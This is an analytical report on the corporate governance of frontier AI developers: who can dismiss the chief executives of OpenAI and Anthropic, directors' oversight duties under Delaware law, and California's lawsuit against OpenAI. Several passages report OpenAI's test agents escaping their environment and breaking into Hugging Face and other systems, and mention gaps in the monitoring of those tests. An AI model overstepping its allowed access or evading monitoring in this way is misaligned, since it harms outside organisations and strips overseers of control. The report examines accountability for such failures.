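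On balance, the evidence suggests that the Foundation has real but limited control. Its safety committee can delay a model that Altman wants to release, and has probably done so without a dispute. The committee has less legal power over training and internal testing, where the 2026 incidents happened, and outsiders cannot see whether it uses that power. If the board tried to dismiss Altman again, its legal position would be at least as strong as in 2023, but employees and investors could still make the company impossible to run. They might not always side with him, however. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra got their way, and many staff might support the board if it acted after a serious accident and published its reasons.

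Several documents would settle some of these doubts, including the contract that defines the committee's approval right and the 2024 board resolution that lists its powers. OpenAI has published neither, but it agreed to send the contract promptly to Bonta's office, so his staff should have a copy. Bonta is now suing the Foundation as well as the company. His staff can also ask OpenAI's managers, at one of their quarterly meetings, whether anyone told Kolter about the break-in that responders found on 5 July.

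## Anthropic's trust and the founder-controlled companies

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They later gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the founders kept a majority of the other shareholder votes. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who "actually gets to say no" when the company's mission and commercial interests conflict. The founders do on most questions, but they cannot on their own stop the directors chosen by the trust from dismissing Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

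### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic describes its share classes on the cover of its registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors; 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, who jointly hold a single share | 50.1% on the same matters | No |
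| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Each continuing founder has one vote in it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides how to vote the share. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, therefore need two of the other five founders to agree with them for a majority.

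The seven also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly an eighth of the company, but their control does not depend on that stake. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's statement that nothing will dilute the votes of Founder LLC or the trust. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which they could do without losing control. Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, under proxies they cannot withdraw, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

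### Who could dismiss Amodei

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Only the board can do that, but the trustees choose four of its seven directors, and those four could vote Amodei out. If they refused, the trustees could replace them with people who were willing.

The trust elected four of the seven directors, the smallest possible majority, so all four would have to agree to remove Dario Amodei or find support elsewhere on the board. The other three directors are Amodei himself, his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected before the listing. If one trust-elected director sided with Dario Amodei, he would keep his job unless his sister or Razavi voted against him.

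For much of 2026, only three of the trust's four seats on the board were filled. Jay Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). With six directors, a vote to dismiss Amodei could have split three to three and failed. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive also broke ties on any matter in which he had no conflict of interest, so Amodei, his sister and Razavi could have outvoted the three directors the trust had elected on ordinary business.

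The founders could not use the Class F share to stop a dismissal, because it gives them no say over the trust's four seats. Public shareholders could not start a dismissal either, because even if they all voted together they would lose to the founders by 49.9% to 50.1%, and winning would give them only three seats.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of stockholders has been able to act against the trustees, as the trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority would rise over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. The designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

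Critics doubted that the trust had any real power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company answered part of this complaint in October 2026 by filing the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement.

The listing also brought employees into the arrangement. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the filing's cover, where Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors and that employees will vote on a few matters.

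If his reading is right, a dispute over Amodei's dismissal could depend on whether the staff sided with the founders. In that case, Anthropic's employees could vote to bring Amodei back, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get Altman back.

Anthropic's employees would have less to gain from a walkout. Rijo reports that those who join a competitor lose their voting stock in the company. The founders would also lose their Class F share once most of them had left.

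Employees have a financial reason to support Amodei, whether or not a dismissal is justified. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders face restrictions on selling for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal. A public fight over the chief executive during that period could reduce the value of shares that employees could not yet sell. But employees also know more than almost anyone else about how the company handles dangerous models, and they might well vote against a chief executive who had ignored their warnings.

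After Altman's dismissal in 2023, investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he answered that "what happened at OpenAI can't happen to us." But four directors could dismiss Amodei, just as four dismissed Altman, and the staff could again strongly influence whether the decision lasted.

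### The trustees and the safety committee

The trust has five seats and, in late October, had four trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July;
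- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps investors and Amodei from choosing them, but it also prevents anyone outside the trust from voting out a trustee who neglects the job.

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company. But trustees who can later take well-paid jobs there have an incentive not to upset its managers, and a ban on taking such jobs for a few years would remove that incentive.

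Anthropic describes its trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety, although Stubbs advises the government on defence and technology. Paul Christiano, a former trustee who did, left in 2024 and now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's Foundation. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety, which seems fair. A former central banker may be very good at judging whether a chief executive is being honest with the board, but he would need technical help to judge whether a model is safe to train.

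According to loops, the trust also had to receive advance notice of certain actions before the listing, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The examples do not include a decision to keep a risky test running, which is the kind of decision that went wrong at OpenAI.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report carried by KSL names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the very large drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's first White House. The trust elected both, so neither owes his seat to the founders. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model, but the report does not mention Anthropic's having that power. Both men are part-time directors, and Narasimhan also has Novartis to run.

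The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, one in which a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its requirements for independent directors. Anthropic says most of its directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and pay committees. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. She therefore helps choose candidates for the board that supervises her brother, although the trustees have the final say on four of the seats.

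No published account shows the trustees or the safety committee overruling Amodei. The trust's clearest test so far was the routine task of filling the vacancy Kreps left, and the trustees let more than four months pass without filling it. Amodei announced the decision to postpone pretraining in November, and the trust's part in that decision is unclear.

### When the founders leave

Anthropic's founders will eventually lose their extra votes. According to KSL, the Class F share ends once most of them have left, and the board then divides into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board in any year. Big American companies have mostly abandoned such boards in favour of annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

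Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. A later chief executive without the support of the founders' votes would depend on the trustees much more than Amodei does. Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the trust to acquire the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

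### Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Three other frontier developers are listed companies whose founders control the votes, and none of them has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Who could dismiss the chief executive against his will |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for four directors, the seven founders for three | The directors whom the trust elects, unless founders and employees overrule the trust |
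| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | No one for long, since he could replace the directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with what is almost certainly a majority | The same |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half between them | The board, if the two founders do not oppose it |

#### Meta

Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of Meta, and his shares carry extra votes. Webull puts his share of the vote at about 60%, so he could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

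In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes from Facebook's outside shareholders supported a proposal for an independent chair, but Mark Zuckerberg used his voting control to defeat it. He told employees that year, in a recording that The Verge published, that he would have lost his job several times without that control.

His votes have also defeated shareholders who wanted more caution. Activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. No one can know whether Meta would have avoided this payment by listening to those shareholders earlier, but they had identified a real problem and could not force the company to address it.

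In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its AI chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and there is no sign that a director had objected first.

#### SpaceX

Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger. Before the listing, SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission that he had about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. The company has since absorbed xAI and sold shares to the public. The June offering raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, so it sold only about 4% of the company, far too small a share to end his voting majority.

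Two episodes from xAI's years as a private company show what founder control allows. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of the change only when CNBC reported it more than a year later. In January 2026, users got xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, before the company imposed its main restrictions. No director is known to have intervened in either case.

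Outsiders with legal powers can still put pressure on SpaceX, as the New York City Council did, but no shareholder could have made Musk testify in person.

#### Alphabet

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai answers to a board that Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace if they vote together. Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so if they disagreed about Pichai, the other shareholders would decide.

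Hassabis and Pichai can therefore both lose their jobs over a safety failure, unlike Zuckerberg or Musk. The people who could dismiss them may not be especially cautious, though. In February 2025, according to a memo that The New York Times obtained, Brin urged staff working on Google's Gemini models to speed up and complained that the company's products had too many filters.

DeepMind's founders tried to get some protection from this structure. They made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014, and later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported, and DeepMind had no way to force it to agree.

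### Whether founder control makes AI safer

Supporters of founder control argue that investors will press a company to release models sooner, and that only executives whom investors cannot dismiss are secure enough to refuse. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

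Zuckerberg's remark to his employees supports part of this argument, since he believed his votes had saved his job. So does the pressure Microsoft and other investors put on OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's founders have not yet had to resist their own shareholders, who did not punish the company for the November delay.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues against guardians whom investors cannot remove. He cites the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the company announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories, and seven American states then sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth nearly $1 billion. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," Fried told Fortune (2026) about the board members, adding that Unilever could not easily remove them however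 much damage they did.

Fried is mainly concerned about losses to shareholders, which someone worried about catastrophic AI might gladly accept. But his point about removal also applies to safety. Control that protects founders from dismissal for being too cautious also protects them if they are reckless. The argument for founder control works only if the founders care more about safety than the investors do. At Meta, some investors cared more about safety than the founder did, and they lost every vote.

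Anthropic's arrangement is better than Meta's or SpaceX's in this respect. The Straits Times notes that it spreads power among seven founders, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Musk. If Amodei wanted to release a model that most of his co-founders thought dangerous, they could outvote him in Founder LLC and elect other people to the three board seats it controls. The trust could then supply the rest of the majority needed to dismiss him. But the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and no public dispute has shown whether they would use these powers against one another.

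Votes also do not protect a company from pressure from the businesses it depends on. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to cover the rent on its chips. Most of Anthropic's business partners hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes, but a long delay that hurt revenue could still cost Anthropic money it had planned to spend. That would put pressure on Amodei even if his job were secure.

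In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, law professors Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. This would give someone at Meta or SpaceX a formal duty to ask about dangerous models. But it would do little to restrain Zuckerberg or Musk if each could still elect and replace the committee's members. The law would also have to let someone else choose them, as Anthropic does with its trust.

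## Directors' and officers' duty to oversee safety, and who can sue

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, such as a dangerous model, to the board, and must not ignore what they learn from it. Officers, including the chief executive, have a similar duty. If directors or officers fail in this duty and the company loses money, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, to recover the loss. A suit over this duty is called a Caremark claim, after the 1996 case that established it, and shareholders rarely win.

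Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million after employees broke federal rules against paying for patient referrals. Its shareholders sued the directors, then settled without the directors paying anything. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because he thought the claim was weak, but he wrote that directors must try to make sure important information reaches them.

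In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and said directors can breach it by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. Either way, shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The company was a bank that had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to follow a law against money laundering. The shareholders lost because the board had put considerable resources into complying with that law.

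### Blue Bell and Boeing

Blue Bell, a privately held Texas ice-cream maker, recalled all its products in April 2015 after listeria bacteria had spread through its plants. Three people died. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) describes how a shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's minutes and used them to show what the directors had not discussed. Inspectors had found faults in the plants since 2009. Management received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the first recall.

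The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited regularly and that management reported to them on "operational issues". Leo Strine, the chief justice, found this insufficient. Manuals and inspections showed only that management was following some of the rules, and managers discuss operations at almost every board meeting. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold little but ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it.

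The ruling let Marchand continue his case without deciding whether he was right. He died in 2022. The board had set up a special committee, which took over the case and returned it to his estate in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*. The case went to trial in February 2026, the first oversight claim to be tried in full. A vice-president testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sold the products (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win, because bad faith is hard to prove.

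*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied the duty to a much larger company with a more complicated product. The facts come from the shareholders' complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. None of the five committees of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. A former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the shareholders pursue both kinds of claim against the directors, alleging that they had no system for monitoring safety and that they had ignored the first crash as a warning.

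The judge dismissed the separate claim against Boeing's officers, so Dennis Muilenburg remained a defendant as a director but not as chief executive. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. That was roughly 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the crisis had cost it before legal expenses. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation or safety experience, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* reports that Boeing also promised an ombudsperson for engineers who do safety work on the regulator's behalf. These reforms may be worth more than the money, since the engineers can now report concerns to the ombudsperson.

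Most oversight claims fail earlier. In 2015 a Delaware judge dismissed one over General Motors' ignition switch, although customers had died, because GM already had a system for reporting risks to its board. The shareholders could argue only that the system should have been better.

### The chief executive's own duty

It was long unclear whether officers who were not directors had an oversight duty. The Delaware Court of Chancery settled the question at its level in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment and taking part in it. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must try to gather information about the areas they run and pass serious warnings upward. Most officers are responsible for one part of a company, but he noted that a chief executive's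 responsibility probably covers all of it.

The suit against Fairhurst still failed. On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors (Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023)). The board could then decide for itself whether to sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders could not sue him on the company's behalf (Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023)).

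A board that wants to pursue an executive can do far more. McDonald's sued its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2020 for lying to an internal investigation about relationships with employees. In 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

### What stands in a shareholder's way

Only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, and normally only one who owned shares when the wrong happened and still owns them. So someone who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November 2026 could not bring one over the break-ins its models had committed earlier that year. The people whose systems the models broke into could not bring one either.

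The next barrier is the demand rule. A claim for the company's losses belongs to the company, so its directors normally decide whether to bring it. A shareholder has to ask them to sue, or give specific reasons why at least half of them could not judge the request fairly. A director may be unable to judge it fairly because they face a serious risk of liability themselves or are too close to someone who does.

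The Blue Bell case nearly ended at this point. Marchand needed to show that directors with eight of the board's 15 votes could not fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and the first judge counted only seven. The Supreme Court added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, because the Kruse family had hired him as an assistant, promoted him and led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to put his name on a college building.

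Shareholders need evidence of this kind before they sue, and Delaware law lets them inspect some company records to look for it. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits an inspection request with making the Boeing settlement possible. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right, so shareholders can now normally see only formal records, such as board minutes and the papers directors received for meetings. To get emails or other internal documents, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those documents are essential.

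This change does little to weaken a claim like Marchand's, because the minutes are the best evidence that a board never discussed a danger. It does much more to weaken a claim that directors ignored a warning, since the warning may have come by email or telephone. It also makes it especially hard to investigate what a chief executive knew.

Directors and officers may owe nothing even if a claim against them succeeds. Delaware companies can adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and since 2022 they can extend it to senior officers. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* points out that the clause does not cover oversight failures, because it cannot excuse bad faith. For officers, it also cannot cover derivative suits. A chief executive could therefore face a derivative claim for gross negligence that would be barred against the other directors,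 though the shareholder would still have to get past the demand rule.

Insurance does more than these clauses to protect individuals. Delaware companies can pay an executive's legal costs in a derivative suit but not the damages or a settlement, though they can buy insurance that covers those. Insurers paid nearly $17 million in a case against the directors and senior managers of Mattel, the toy maker, over infant deaths linked to a sleeper, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mattel Strikes $17 Million Deal in Sleeper Death Investors Suit*. Blue Bell's leaders had no such insurance, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) suggests this is why they went to trial.

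For an insured chief executive, the threat is mostly the lawsuit itself, including the evidence that comes out. Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders faced a trial in July 2025 over claims that they had ignored warnings about misuse of users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. They settled on the second day (Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*), before Zuckerberg had testified.

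### Companies outside Delaware

A company can avoid much of this by incorporating elsewhere. Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, makes directors and officers liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. Texas went further in May 2025, allowing listed companies to bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3% of the shares. Tesla adopted that limit within days.

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. If it used the highest ownership threshold Texas allows, a group of shareholders would have needed to hold about $53 billion of its shares, at the June listing price, to sue Musk on the company's behalf. That is about seven-tenths of the shares SpaceX sold to the public. A developer can choose the law that will apply to its directors, and one with a controlling founder can do so without much support from other shareholders.

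### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law also requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. An Anthropic director could therefore vote to delay a profitable model because it might hurt people outside the company, and shareholders would find it hard to prove that the vote was improper.

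The duty is a much weaker way to punish directors who give safety too little weight. A director satisfies it by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of the result. A director who considered the danger to the public for an hour and then approved the release would probably satisfy it. Unless the charter says otherwise, breaching the duty does not count as bad faith, so a clause excusing carelessness can usually protect directors from damages.

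The people it mentions cannot enforce it. Directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

The minimum holding needed to sue over the balancing duty is much larger at OpenAI than at Anthropic. When investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, 2% of its shares was worth $10 billion. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, and many pension funds presumably own that many. The minimums apply only to balancing-duty suits, so someone with a single share can still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

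On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must also follow the stricter rule that the attorneys general obtained, which lets them consider only the company's mission. If minutes showed that directors had knowingly let revenue decide a safety question, a shareholder could argue that they had deliberately broken the company's own rules, which is much closer to bad faith. It would be odd for an investor to sue because the board had put revenue first, but a former employee who kept some shares might.

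### A claim over the Hugging Face incident

The table compares two hypothetical shareholder claims. The first is over OpenAI's failure to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, and the second is over the same events at a listed Delaware developer structured like Anthropic.

| What the shareholder needs | Against OpenAI | Against the listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares owned at the time and since | Investors and some current or former employees qualify; the public cannot buy shares | Anyone who had already bought a share qualifies |
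| Board records | The Group's minutes; those of the safety committee belong to the Foundation | Minutes of the board and of its safety committee |
| A board that cannot fairly decide whether to sue | Altman sits on the board, and some directors have business ties to him or the company | The chief executive and his sister hold two of seven seats, but the trust chose four of the others |
| No reporting system | Weak, because OpenAI has a safety committee and a framework | Weak for the same reason; stronger at a company with no such committee |
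| Directors who ignored warnings | No sign yet that any warning reached them | The same |
| Losses to the company | Legal costs, lost research time and anything it pays California | The same, with a fall in the share price as possible further evidence |

On the public facts, I expect the claim against OpenAI's directors to fail. They had a committee responsible for safety, which puts them in a much better position than Blue Bell's or Boeing's directors. A shareholder could argue that the committee dealt with releases and had no way of hearing about internal tests, but a judge could answer, as in GM's case, that the shareholder was only asking for a better system.

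The claim that directors ignored warnings depends on what they knew. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff told the board about the activity they noticed before the attack. The claim would be much stronger if board minutes showed that directors had learned of the break-in found on 5 July and let cyber evaluations resume two days later without asking questions. Directors would also face more legal risk if a similar attack happened again, because they could not claim to have missed the warning from this one. Boeing's directors were in that position between the two crashes.

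The safety committee sits in the Foundation, but a shareholder in OpenAI Group has a right to inspect the Group's records and probably not the Foundation's. If the Group's minutes contained little about safety, that would help the shareholder's case at first, but the directors could then produce the Foundation's minutes to show that someone had been overseeing safety.

In theory, Altman is more exposed to liability as an officer. His duty to gather information covers the whole company, and OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A shareholder could call this gross negligence, which is easier to prove than bad faith. But the board would probably decide whether to sue him, unless at least half its members were too close to him. The shareholder could point out that Altman and D'Angelo both hold stakes in Cerebras, but would need similar evidence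 about several other directors.

Shareholders who could sue would be easier to find at the listed developer, but its directors would be harder to disqualify from deciding whether the company should sue its chief executive. The four directors chosen by the trust do not owe him their seats, so a court would probably let them make that decision. An independent board therefore protects its chief executive from shareholders' suits, which is reasonable only if the board is willing to act against him itself.

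### Applying the duty to AI developers

A Stanford Law School post argues that boards can already face oversight claims over recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that change how they improve. It recommends that directors ask whether people must approve such changes, whether the systems run in sandboxes and whether the company keeps logs that nobody can alter. No one had brought such a case when the post appeared.

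Part of the post's argument applies to the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The post says that because monitoring AI systems is expensive, a company that does without it has usually made a deliberate economic choice, which could help to show bad faith. But directors and managers are supposed to choose where to spend money, and the post accepts that courts usually defer to them. A shareholder would also need evidence that someone had warned the directors or managers that the unmonitored runs were dangerous.

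CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about boards that use AI, argues more cautiously that the technology does not change the legal standard or make directors "insurers of technological performance". A Delaware judge would probably agree. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' networks, because the shareholders had not shown bad faith.

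Courts have been more willing to find bad faith when a board ignored a legal obligation than when it misjudged a business risk. Stanford Law School therefore advises company lawyers to present AI safety to boards as a compliance matter, and thinks California's SB 53 helps them do so. A board whose lawyers never mentioned the law has a governance problem, but one that disregarded their advice may have acted in bad faith. SB 53 is a rather weak basis for this, since it lets developers write their own frameworks. Still, a director who knew that staff were violating the published framework would face a serious risk of liability.

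The duty protects shareholders, not the public, which is the serious objection to relying on it. Zurn wrote that the passengers who died and their families were the main victims in Boeing's case, but her court was concerned with "Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders." The damages go to the company that caused the harm. If an AI system badly hurt strangers and its developer lost nothing, shareholders would have no losses to recover, even if the directors had behaved terribly.

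In 2014 the law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argued that directors and officers of the most important banks should face stricter liability. Most large investors own shares in many companies, so they suffer when one bank's failure damages the whole economy, even if the bank's own shareholders were content with the risk. The argument seems to apply equally to frontier developers, since a pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic also owns shares in the hospitals, utilities and software companies that a runaway model might attack. But Delaware courts still count only the losses of the company whose directors are being sued, and Armour and Gordon's approach would do nothing for people who own no shares.

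## Government lawsuits and sworn evidence in court

A state attorney general can sue an AI developer on behalf of the public, including people who own no shares in the company but could have their computers attacked by its models. The suit also lets the state demand the company's records and then question its managers about them under oath, while Congress rarely manages to do both.

### How a court case extracts evidence

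In California, the attorney general can serve an investigative subpoena before suing, and a judge can enforce it. A lawsuit then opens discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The company has to hand over relevant emails, messages and logs, except confidential communications with its lawyers, and answer written questions under oath. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. In California these can usually last up to seven hours, while a member of Congress often gets five minutes to question a witness at a hearing.

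If the state lists the subjects it wants to cover, the company must produce the people who know most about them, not whichever executive it prefers. SpaceX could send a government-affairs executive to the New York City Council, but in court OpenAI would have to produce someone who understood how it monitored its test runs.

A judge can punish a refusal to give evidence without waiting for a prosecutor. The judge can fine the company, treat a disputed fact as proven against it or, in extreme cases, decide the whole case for the other side. A person who defies a direct order can go to jail for contempt. By contrast, the Senate's contempt case against Ralph de la Torre seems to have stalled at the Justice Department.

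Since a 1992 appeal involving the insurer Liberty Mutual, California courts have normally blocked the deposition of a company's top executive unless that person has unique or superior knowledge of the dispute. The courts expect the other side to question lower-ranking employees first. To depose Sam Altman about the Hugging Face incident, the state would probably need documents or testimony suggesting that he had direct knowledge of it or made relevant decisions himself.

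The public may also see little of the evidence gathered in discovery. Judges often let companies keep sensitive records confidential unless they are used at trial, and most civil cases settle before then.

### California's two claims against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed his 31-page complaint in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It makes two claims, and no court has tested either.

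The first uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means likely to mislead the public, so the state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while deliberately removing safeguards from the models it was testing. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

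The second claim is public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safety or the use of a road. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the tests expose companies, public bodies and people online to more danger than any benefit to society can justify.

Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and in 2019 they agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. Bonta's case looks more like a traditional nuisance than either of these, since he alleges that a dangerous activity escaped from the place where OpenAI was conducting it. It will be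 harder for him to show that the danger continues and threatens the public at large, not only the organisations that the agents broke into.

#### What the state wants a judge to order

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026) and give up any profits from the practices he is challenging (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he is also seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's cover does not list them.

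The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted only 80 losses of control against two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a judge could instead count misleading statements, of which there may be a great many. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and ordered the company to pay $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million.

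The orders probably matter more than the money, because OpenAI can rewrite its own safety framework but would be in contempt of court if it ignored an order to monitor every test run.

#### Where SB 53 fits

The complaint's cover cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and news reports describe the same two claims. A violation of SB 53, California's AI disclosure law, could still support the unfair competition claim, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice.

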